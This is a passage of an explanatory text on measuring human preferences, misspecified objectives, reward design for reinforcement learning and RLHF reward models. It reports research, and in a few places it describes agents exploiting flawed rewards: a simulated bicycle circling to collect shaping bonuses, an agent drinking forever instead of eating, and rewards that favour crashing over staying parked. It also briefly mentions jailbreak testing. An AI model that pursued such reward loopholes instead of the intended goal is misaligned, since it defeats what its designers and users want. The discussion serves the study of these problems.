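### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared two ways of asking people about the same bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both have an expected value of about $3.95. Participants first chose the bet they would rather play and later put a price on each bet separately.

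| Experiment | Participants | Price asked for | Of those choosing the safer bet, share pricing the long shot higher | Of those choosing the long shot, share pricing the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 2, imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 3, bets played for money | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

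The percentages are shares of choices because each participant judged several pairs. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants reversed every time they chose the safer bet.

Carelessness can't explain this. Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p and sometimes misreport their preference. Then p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to produce the results of the first experiment, but it can never exceed 0.25.

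A person with such answers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose someone prices the long shot at $7 and the safer bet at $4, but would rather have the safer bet. They will buy the long shot for $7, swap it for the safer bet and sell that for $4. They then own neither bet and have lost $3, and the same trades can be repeated.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. A long shot needs a large adjustment, so its price ends up too high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which varied the amounts, supports this account. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the other bet's prize, the more people priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to which bet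 they chose (−0.03).

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain away preference reversals in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979; reprinted in Grether, Plott and colleagues, 2012). They controlled for possible causes such as weak incentives, but the reversals remained. Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals outside the laboratory, among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Collins and James (2015) credit a 1996 study by Cox and Grether, which used repeated auctions, with reducing the number of reversals.

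### Gains, losses and wording

In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one in three chance of saving all 600 and a two in three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one in three chance that nobody would die and a two in three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme, although the outcomes were the same in both versions.

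Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the question in 36 samples and found an effect roughly half the original size. Part of the effect may come from readers who take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200".

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's alternative to expected utility, explains such results by a reference point. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from that point, avoid risk for most gains but seek it for most losses, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Suppose someone who has $100 and counts losses double is offered an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100. If they judge the bet as a change, it is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 200 = −25, so they refuse. If they judge the same bet by how much money they would end up with, it is an even chance of $250 or nothing, which is worth 125 against the 100 they have now, so they accept.

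There is stronger evidence that people's choices depart from expected utility than there is for any one theory of why. Andreoni and Sprenger's results count against prospect theory's claim that people distort probabilities, and fit better with a direct liking for certainty. Under either theory, someone writing a loss function faces the same practical difficulty, which is that a user may name one penalty when asked about losing a letter and another when asked about keeping one.

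### One person, several utility curves

To measure a client's utility for money, a decision analyst usually asks the client to compare a sure amount with a gamble. In the certainty method, the analyst fixes the gamble and asks what sure amount would be equally good. In the probability method, the analyst fixes all the amounts and asks what probability of winning would make the gamble as good as the sure amount. If the client obeys the axioms of expected utility, both methods must give the same utility curve.

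In *Sources of Indeterminacy in von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1981) sorted 28 published utility curves by the method used to measure them, and the two methods gave nearly opposite results. Of the 17 curves from the certainty method, 16 showed risk seeking for losses and 13 showed risk aversion for gains. Of the 11 from the probability method, 9 showed risk aversion for losses and 8 showed risk seeking for gains.

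The curves came from five studies of different people, so something other than the method might have caused the difference. Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) therefore asked the same people linked questions in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*. Suppose someone says that $400 for certain is as good as an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. With u(1,000) = 1 and u(0) = 0, the utility of $400 is 0.5. Later the researcher asks what chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, would be as good as $400 for certain. The consistent answer is 50%, and an answer of 60% would put the utility at 0.6. The probability method, which asks for the chance, did give systematically higher utilities than asking for the certain amount.

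Hershey and colleagues list four more decisions that can influence the result:

- which probabilities and amounts the gambles contain;
- whether they mix gains with losses;
- whether the client takes on a risk or gives one up;
- how the analyst describes the situation.

The published version of their paper, *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions* (1982), presents evidence for all five effects. In *Bias in Utility Assessments*, Johnson and Schkade (1989) found that suggesting a starting number could change the size and even the direction of the bias.

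The email user's 80% came from the probability method, so it may be too high. If 70% were more accurate, hiding a legitimate email would be about 3.3 times as bad as letting spam through, rather than five times as bad, and the threshold for moving a message would fall from 83% to 77%.

### Objectives people leave out

People have to think of their objectives before they can weigh them. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list everything that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a list of about 30 objectives, ticked those that applied to them and marked which of these they had already written down.

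| Decision | Students | Ticked objectives they had listed | Ticked objectives they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time MBA, already chosen | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive MBA, already chosen | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship, not yet chosen | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

Students missed objectives that mattered to them. In the second study, they ranked their top ten a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. About 35% of the students had missed the objective they ranked first. In the third study, students had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. On average, they rated the missed objectives 6.8 out of 9 and the ones they had listed 7.4. They gave only 2.9 to an irrelevant objective that the researchers had slipped in, so they weren't rating everything highly.

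Keeney had seen something similar as a consultant to Seagate, a disc drive maker that was building a software company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and combined their answers into 39 objectives. The executives agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted, but on average each had named only 36% of it. This is weaker evidence than the student studies, because an executive could accept the group's list without endorsing every item on it.

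Bond and colleagues didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. In a conversation, people can add a forgotten objective when an option looks wrong to them, but a written objective function gives an omitted objective a weight of zero until someone changes the function. The can-collecting robot's owner may care about quiet and her carpet, but she is unlikely to think of either while deciding how many points a can is worth.

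### Prices people refuse to name

Some people refuse to give a number at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo trade-off" for a trade between something sacred, such as a life or a loyalty, and something ordinary, such as money. In a study he and his colleagues published in 2000, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a boy's liver transplant or save the hospital $1 million. They condemned him for choosing the money. Even when he chose the boy, they thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide. But when he had to choose between two boys who both needed a transplant, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

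An objective function with a term for lives and a term for money puts a price on a life anyway, and a threshold for acting can do the same. The railway's 5% threshold for replacing a wheel implies that a missed crack is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If a needless replacement costs $2,000, the implied cost of a miss is $38,000. If the only harm from a miss is a one in a thousand chance of killing one person, the railway has priced a life at $38 million. If that chance is one in ten, the price is $380,000. People at the railway may never have considered either figure, so neither is evidence of what they value.

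A person could insist that no amount of money is worth any chance of a death, however small. This breaks the continuity axiom, because then no gamble between a large saving and a death is exactly as good as a small saving. Hardly anyone acts on this view, which would mean replacing every wheel that had any chance of being cracked and spending nothing on comfort while any risk remained. When people refuse to name a price, they give better evidence of what they think about naming prices than of how they would trade money against risk.

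### Utility, happiness and usefulness

The word "utility" adds to the confusion. In ordinary English it means usefulness, and in the eighteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used it for whatever tends to produce pleasure or prevent pain. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility only represents which gambles a person prefers. A letter from a dead friend may be useless and still have a high utility, and a person can prefer a future in which their grandchildren do well, even if they won't live to enjoy it.

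People can also choose an experience that feels worse. In a 1993 experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water became slightly warmer, though still unpleasant. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and more, yet 22 of 32 volunteers chose to repeat it. Kahneman later called what choices reveal "decision utility" and the quality of the experience "experienced utility". Someone who asks "how happy would this make you?" is asking about experienced utility, so the answer may not predict choices between gambles.

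### Are preferences discovered or constructed?

Plott came to argue that people have stable preferences and discover them through practice and feedback. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that when a decision is unfamiliar, people instead construct a preference as they answer, from whatever the question brings to mind.

If Plott is right, a strange answer is a measurement error, so the analyst should offer real stakes and practice, ask several times and expect the answers to converge. Lichtenstein and Slovic think there may be no existing value for the answers to converge on. In that case, the analyst is helping to form the preference and should choose a procedure the client can defend afterwards, such as one that brings up every important consideration.

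The drop in reversals in repeated auctions favours Plott, though bidders also see each other's bids and may copy the market's price. *Estimating Utility Functions in the Presence of Response Error* seems to support him too. People in that study judged air pollution policies by their cost, illness and deaths, and their direct ratings of outcomes were quite stable over two weeks. But stable answers to one form of question don't show that people would answer another form the same way, and the inconsistencies arise between forms. Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants were also consistent within each task, since 70% in the first experiment never priced a safer bet above the long shot paired with it.

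The blog post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* describes Busemeyer and Townsend's 1993 model of how people might construct preferences. In this model, a person's attention moves between possible consequences, each adding weight to an option until one option reaches a threshold. Under time pressure the threshold is low, so the option the person already leaned towards tends to win. More thinking can lead to a different choice even if the person's values stay the same. One reader objected that simple utility models already predict a good deal, such as that demand falls when prices rise. That is a fair defence of using utility functions to describe markets, but a prediction about thousands of buyers can be right even if none of them could put a reliable number on what they want.

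People seem to construct their preferences when asked, rather than discover them, for the trade-offs that matter most here. Few people have had practice at weighing a lost email against a spam message, and hardly any at putting a number on a death. Plott's account is more plausible for everyday purchases, where people choose often and live with the results. The objectives that students missed fit either view, because students who saw the list of 30 possibilities may have remembered what they already wanted or started to want something new.

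### What decision analysts do about it

Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested ways to get people to list more objectives in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010). They asked 295 business students to list their objectives in choosing an internship. The students listed 6.4 on average, and each then received one of six further requests.

| Request | Objectives added, on average |
|---|---|
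| Review the list and add any that are missing | 0.55 |
| The same, after reading that most people miss over half | 2.77 |
| After the same warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| After the same warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
| After the same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |
| After the same warning, consider four named categories | 3.56 |

Asking people to check their lists of objectives had almost no effect until they believed that something was missing. The students rated the added objectives about as highly as the original ones, 7.2 against 7.3 out of 9, so they weren't just adding filler. In another study in the paper, giving examples backfired. Students who saw four sample objectives later recognised, on average, 10.8 that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. Bond and colleagues recommend writing a list alone, then trying to double it, and only then consulting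 a prepared list or other people.

Analysts also check answers against each other and ask the client to resolve any conflict. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried this with 11 of the 14 people in their third experiment. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so when the interviewer showed them how they could lose money. The other two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings. The nine who changed ended up with consistent answers, but the interviewer pressed quite hard, so the new answers may be no closer to what those people wanted.

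*Lottery Equivalents* proposes another remedy, which is to compare gambles with other gambles instead of with sure things. The analyst offers a 50% chance of $400 and asks what chance of $1,000 would be as good. If the client says 25%, then 0.5 × u(400) = 0.25, which again makes the utility of $400 equal to 0.5. Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility works well for choices away from certainty, which is a good reason to expect this method to help, but the method doesn't address forgotten objectives or the choice of reference point.

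Asking someone the same question again later and averaging their answers reduces random error. Bond and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Vul and Pashler in which the average of a person's two guesses at a fact was more accurate than either guess. Preferences can't be checked against a fact in this way, and averaging can't remove a bias that affects every answer in the same direction.

Analysts can also work with a range of values and see whether the decision changes within it. If the email user's answers put the ratio somewhere between 5 and 9, the threshold lies between 83% and 90%, and the choice of ratio affects only the messages that fall between those two figures. The user can look at a few of those messages and say where each should go, which is much easier than saying how many spam messages one lost letter is worth.

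## How do objectives written by experts depart from what they want?

Engineers often choose a target that someone already measures. The makers of a widely used American health-risk algorithm wanted to find patients who needed extra care. Need is hard to measure, but insurance claims record what each patient costs, so the makers trained the algorithm to predict the next year's costs. Hospitals used its scores to offer patients with complex illnesses more nursing and appointments.

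Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined the scores of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

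The algorithm did not use race as an input. The gap arose because it predicted cost, and care for Black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, which can make it hard to reach a clinic even with insurance, and lower trust in doctors. The algorithm therefore gave a lower score to a sick patient who received little care, and predicting cost more accurately would not have fixed this.

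To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real algorithm would probably not do as well, because it would have to predict each patient's illnesses, whereas the simulation used the actual ones.

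They also trained new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the target. When the target was cost, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of all costs and the group chosen by cost for 16.5%, so the switch would have made the algorithm less useful to a hospital that cared only about spending. Doctors made the final decision on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3% if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

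The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, it then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health, which removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure. The new target is still a proxy for what the hospital wants to know, which is who would benefit from the programme. Someone with five stable conditions may benefit less than someone with one that is getting worse, and patients who rarely see a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

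### Testing a reward by its trade-offs

An objective can include the right things and still weigh them badly. Suppose a self-driving car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 50 for a crash, while a parked car scores 0. Driving then scores higher than staying parked if the car averages more than 50 km between crashes. At one crash per 50 km, a commuter who lived 25 km from work would crash about once a day. If the designer would accept no more than one crash in 500,000 km, the penalty should be 500,000 points.

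This test reverses the von Neumann–Morgenstern method by deriving choices between gambles from the numbers. The designer then checks whether those choices are acceptable. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox assigns 10 points to a completed trip, −50 to a crash and 0 to staying parked. A trip with a 10% chance of a crash has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the 0 for staying parked, so maximising the reward means taking a trip that hardly anyone would take.

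Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, applied such tests to published research. They reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the score of a car that crashed halfway to its destination with the score of one that stayed parked. In seven of those nine, the reward function scored the crashed car higher.

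For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash before it would score higher by staying parked. They compared the results with a rough estimate of the crash rate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the US. Even under the reward function that allowed the fewest crashes, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still score higher than a parked car.

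One of the reward functions that Knox reproduces gives up to 1 point per step for speed and takes away 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed make up for a crash. Its designers probably never considered that trade-off, just as the railway may never have considered the price it implicitly put on a life.

These figures describe what the rewards favour, not how the trained cars drove. One of the nine papers concerned a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply. A designer could defend a low penalty on practical grounds, because early in training, when the car drives badly, a high one might teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its proper value as the driving improves. The designer still has to specify that value, and none of the nine reward functions seems to contain it.

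Raising a penalty can also fail because some training programs clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. A penalty of 1,000,000 for a crash then counts no more than a reward of 1 for arriving.

Checking the weights doesn't reveal what the designer has left out. Knox and colleagues listed eight things that a driving objective should cover, including passengers' experience and obeying the law, and judged that each of the ten reward functions they studied in detail lacked at least one. Even progress is hard to define. If a car earns points in proportion to the share of the route it completes, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

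One suggestion is to express every consequence in money, so that the terms of the objective can be added without arbitrary weights. Some prices already exist. For example, in 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million when assessing small reductions in risk. A common unit makes the trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to decide how much money to assign to a passenger's fear.

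### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Most designers find a reward by trial and error. They write one, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way. The method catches obvious mistakes, but it may produce a reward that works only with the algorithm used to test it.

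Booth and colleagues tested this in a simple computer game called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can't eat while thirsty. At each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to avoid being hungry for as many of the game's 200 steps as possible, so one correct reward is 1 for each step when the agent isn't hungry and 0 for each step when it is.

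The researchers trained four learning algorithms with each of 107 reward functions that experts had written for the game. They scored the results by the true aim, the number of steps without hunger over 5,000 games. In an extreme case, one reward function scored 232,055 with the algorithm DDQN and 107 with another, A2C. When they repeated the test 30 times, the gap shrank to roughly 139,000 against 15,000.

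They also ranked the reward functions by score under each algorithm and compared the rankings. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the correlation was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms. It was 0.25 for the sixth pair, and the best reward function for both of those algorithms was the true aim itself. Random variation between training runs also lowers these correlations, so the true agreement may be somewhat higher.

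Changing the discount factor had a similar effect. Across 5,196 reward functions, the correlation between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07. This is weaker evidence of tuning to an algorithm, because a new discount factor can change which behaviour is best, as it did for the can-collecting robot.

### Thirty people write a reward

In the second part of the study, Booth and colleagues watched 30 people design rewards for the game. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, though most were students and seven were undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and the ten best results earned a $10 bonus.

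| Result | Participants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reward correct when food and water were in adjacent corners | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| Reward correct in every layout | 14 of 30 | 47% |
| Reward wrong in at least one layout | 16 of 30 | 53% |
| Had tried a reward that did much better than their final one with some standard algorithm | 15 of 22 | 68% |

The last row covers only people who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts. One of them tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored only 1,031. Booth and colleagues count these cases as overfitting. Their test is easy to fail, because an earlier reward had to beat the submitted one with only one of three algorithms, and those algorithms may not have been set up the way the participant had chosen. The 53% is more worrying, because it concerns which behavior the rewards encourage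 and doesn't depend on how well any algorithm learns.

Most of the wrong rewards had a common cause. In the study, 83% of participants set the numbers by judging how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and chose these rewards:

| Situation | Participant's reward | True aim |
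|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 | 0 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 | 0 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Under this reward, the agent's best policy is to stay at the water and drink forever. Suppose the food is nine steps away. Even on a lucky trip, the agent earns 9 × 0.3 on the way there and about 10 while eating, then loses 9 on the way back because it is thirsty. The trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, while drinking for the same number of steps earns 8.4.

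The participant's ranking of the four situations was reasonable, except that it placed thirst without hunger below hunger without thirst. Swapping those two numbers would not have made the reward safe, because the problem comes from giving a reward of 0.3 for a situation the agent can stay in indefinitely. People who write rewards this way score each situation separately, while the algorithm looks for the behavior that earns the highest total.

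The study used one small game, and its designers knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve. Someone designing a reward for driving can get more things wrong and has no agreed measure to check the reward against.

### Bonuses for getting closer

Any of the available algorithms could have learned the game from the true aim alone, yet 97% of the participants added rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. It is tempting because an agent that earns nothing until it succeeds may try actions for a long time before it gets any useful signal.

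Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers, which rewarded habits such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These habits usually go with good driving, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. In the racing game, the researchers themselves reported that their cars took poor lines partly because the reward kept them near the centre of the track.

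An agent can also pursue a bonus instead of the goal. Suppose it gets 1 point for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step away. From five steps away, going straight to the goal earns 5 points. Stepping back and forth for 100 steps earns 50, and without a time limit the total can grow forever. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that an agent controlling a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles when it was rewarded for riding towards a goal and not penalised for riding away.

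As with the runner's bonuses, charging for each step away removes the profit from the loop. The 1999 theorem mentioned there, by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, makes this idea general. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays a bonus for moving from s to s′ of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

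The potentials in the middle each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the task ends in a state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The result is the same if the task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the first term then shrinks towards 0. Since the starting state doesn't depend on the policy, the bonus adds the same amount to every policy's return and doesn't change which policy is best.

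In the example, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and let γ be 0.9. The first step, from a distance of 5 to a distance of 4, earns 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4. Going back earns −0.5. The discounted bonuses add up to 5 whether the agent goes straight to the goal or steps back and forth forever, so the choice between the two depends only on the original reward.

Ng and colleagues also proved that a bonus without this form changes the best policy in at least one environment, though it may do no harm in the environment at hand. Knox warns that people often overlook the theorem's assumptions. For example, if a time limit stops the agent partway, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) depends on where the agent stopped and no longer cancels out when policies are compared. The theorem also guarantees only that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if a car's reward penalizes crashes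 too little, shaping of this form won't correct it.

Knox and colleagues found that eight of the driving papers they studied in detail used shaping, but none of the eight distinguished the parts of the reward that were hints from the parts that were the goal. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. Researchers can then change the second freely and judge every agent by the first. This takes little effort and would have exposed many of the problems above, but it doesn't help if the designer gets the first function wrong.

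### Treating the written reward as evidence

A reward that works in one place may fail in another. Suppose a designer wants an office robot to avoid a carpet if the detour is short. In the first office, the detour takes 4 extra steps, and the robot should take it. In the second, it takes 12, and the robot should cross the carpet. If each step carries a penalty of 1, a carpet penalty of 20 works in the first office and a penalty of 3 works in the second, but neither works in both. A designer adjusting this one number by trial and error may, for some time, keep fixing the robot's behavior in one office and breaking it in the other.

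In 2018, Ellis Ratner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan proposed letting the designer write a separate reward for each environment. Their method then looks for a single reward that explains the behaviour each of these produces in its own environment. If the designer sets a penalty at 20 in one environment, where any value above 4 produces the same behaviour, and at 3 in another, where any value below 12 does, then any value between 4 and 12 fits both. In user studies with a grid world and a robot arm, people worked faster, found the task easier and ended up with better rewards when they designed separate rewards than when they designed one for all the environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment involved only a few of the considerations that mattered overall.

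The method builds on inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and four colleagues introduced in 2017. They assume that a designer picks a reward because it produces good behaviour in the environments the designer had in mind. If w* is the true reward and w the written one, the probability of writing w is proportional to

exp(β × the value, according to w*, of the behaviour that w produces in training).

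Here β measures how good the designer is at choosing. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

The main example in "Inverse Reward Design" is a robot whose designer thought about grass and dirt paths but forgot about lava, because the training maps had none. An agent that takes the written reward literally treats lava as harmless and walks across it. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as no evidence of lava's value, because it would have produced the same behaviour in training whatever lava was worth. If lava could equally well be worth −100 or +100, its average value is 0, and an agent that went by the average would still have no reason to avoid it. The researchers therefore made the agent plan for the worst of a sample of likely rewards, and in their simulations it entered lava much less often than the literal agent.

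The drawback of this caution is that the agent may also avoid a harmless new doormat. The approach also depends on the designer's reward working in the training environments. Booth and colleagues see support for the approach in their own study, where many rewards worked in the easy layouts and failed in the hard ones. But five people wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and those rewards would give the method misleading evidence.

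### Starting from outcomes

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) presents a method for preventing errors before anyone trains an agent. The designer lists objectives and asks why each one matters until the answers reach something wanted for its own sake. For example, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for each objective, such as the length of the trip in seconds, and draws a diagram of which outcomes cause which. An algorithm uses the diagram to choose the cheapest set of outcomes that covers the rest, so that the reward doesn't count the same harm twice.

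The last step sets the weights by asking the designer to compare hypothetical trips. Suppose only time and money matter, and a minute is worth between $0 and $2. If the designer would pay $10 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth at least $1, and the next question can test $1.50. Each answer halves the range, so seven questions narrow it to less than 2 cents. With more outcomes, the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. The method needs far fewer questions than the 10³⁰ required to assign a value to every possible image from a tiny camera, but it works only if the reward is a weighted sum of the chosen outcomes.

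Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never conflict, because each question concerns something that earlier answers left open. That means the method can't detect a mistaken answer. If a designer who values a minute at 40 cents says yes to the first question because of how it is worded, every later question will be based on a value above $1. Decision analysts guard against this by asking for the same preference in several ways.

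The choice of outcomes has a weakness too. If the diagram gives speed and following distance as the only causes of collisions, and both are easier to measure than collisions, the algorithm can drop collisions from the reward and keep the causes. A car would then earn points for driving slowly even where that prevented no crash, which is close to the kind of shaping that Knox advises against. Asking why a listed objective matters also won't reveal objectives that the designer forgot to list, and the business students often forgot some.

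Shi and Knox prove results about the cost of the chosen set and the number of questions, but they don't report testing the method with real designers or training an agent on a finished reward. Designers could apply Knox and colleagues' tests to such a reward before training, starting with whether it scores a crash halfway to the destination above staying parked.

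## Does a reward function learned from people measure what they value?

Designers who can't write a good reward function can instead ask people to judge behaviour and train a reward model on their judgements. The model scores a piece of behaviour, such as a chatbot's reply to a question, and the score serves as the reward. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train chatbots in the early 2020s.

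### From choices to a score

Most of these systems learn from comparisons. A person, called a rater, reads a question with two replies, A and B, and picks the better one. The designer then fits the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a rater picks A from the scores u(A) and u(B):

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / [exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B))].

Only the difference between the scores matters. If A wins 75% of its comparisons with B, its odds are 3 to 1, so exp(u(A) − u(B)) = 3 and the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10. Training finds this difference by minimising log loss on the raters' choices. The average loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and falls to its minimum of 0.56 when A's score is 1.10 higher.

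The reward model is a neural network that reads the text, so it can also score replies that nobody has compared. In the last stage, the chatbot writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The formula fits a single rater who makes random mistakes, more often when two replies are close in value. For such a rater, a 75% win rate indicates how much better A is. But the same 75% could come from four raters who each always make the same choice, three picking A and one picking B. Suppose each of the three gains 1 from getting A instead of B, and the fourth loses 10. On average, A then leaves the raters 1.75 worse off, yet the reward model still scores A 1.10 higher. That gap would be the same if the fourth rater lost 1,000, because it depends on how many raters chose A, not on how much each gains or loses.

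Averaging gains across people requires a further assumption, because each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have an arbitrary scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual argument for averaging, a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI system obey the axioms and share the same beliefs, and the system prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. Someone therefore has to judge that the fourth rater's loss is ten times as large as another rater's gain. That judgment may be easy if the losses are in money or years of healthy life, but the raters' comparisons contain no information about it.

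### Hidden differences between raters

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to help school students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students may never find out how they could afford college.

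With unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the researchers prove, the reward model ranks replies by their Borda count, a rule long used in voting. A reply's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins. Suppose five raters rank three replies like this:

| Raters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, 60% prefer A to reply C, and all of them prefer B to C. B then wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins only 60%. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 above A, although most raters prefer A to B. If the designer had left C out of the data, A would have scored higher than B. The order of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the raters saw.

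Raters can exploit this. If the three who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B wins 40% of its comparisons, C wins 50%, and A ranks first.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of machine learning methods for collective decisions, still treats the Borda result as the standard account of how RLHF handles disagreement. It also reports a limit of the comparison with voting that Dai and Fleisig pointed out in 2024. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a chatbot can write an unlimited number of different replies, and it changes as more data comes in.

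The Borda count isn't always worse than an average of utilities. It gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the low-income students but limits the influence of a small group with fanatical views. If the hidden differences add the same kind of random noise to every reply, the reward model generally ranks replies by expected utility.

However, Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can recover the expected-utility ranking in every case from comparisons alone. For example, the four raters make the same choices whether the fourth loses 10 or 2 from A, but the average changes from a loss of 1.75 to a gain of 0.25. A designer could recover the right average by asking people for numbers, but those numbers would be unreliable because they depend heavily on how someone asks for them.

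As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each reply. They used a public dataset in which some raters had picked the more helpful of two replies and others had picked the less harmful one, but they did not tell the models which criterion each rater had used. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

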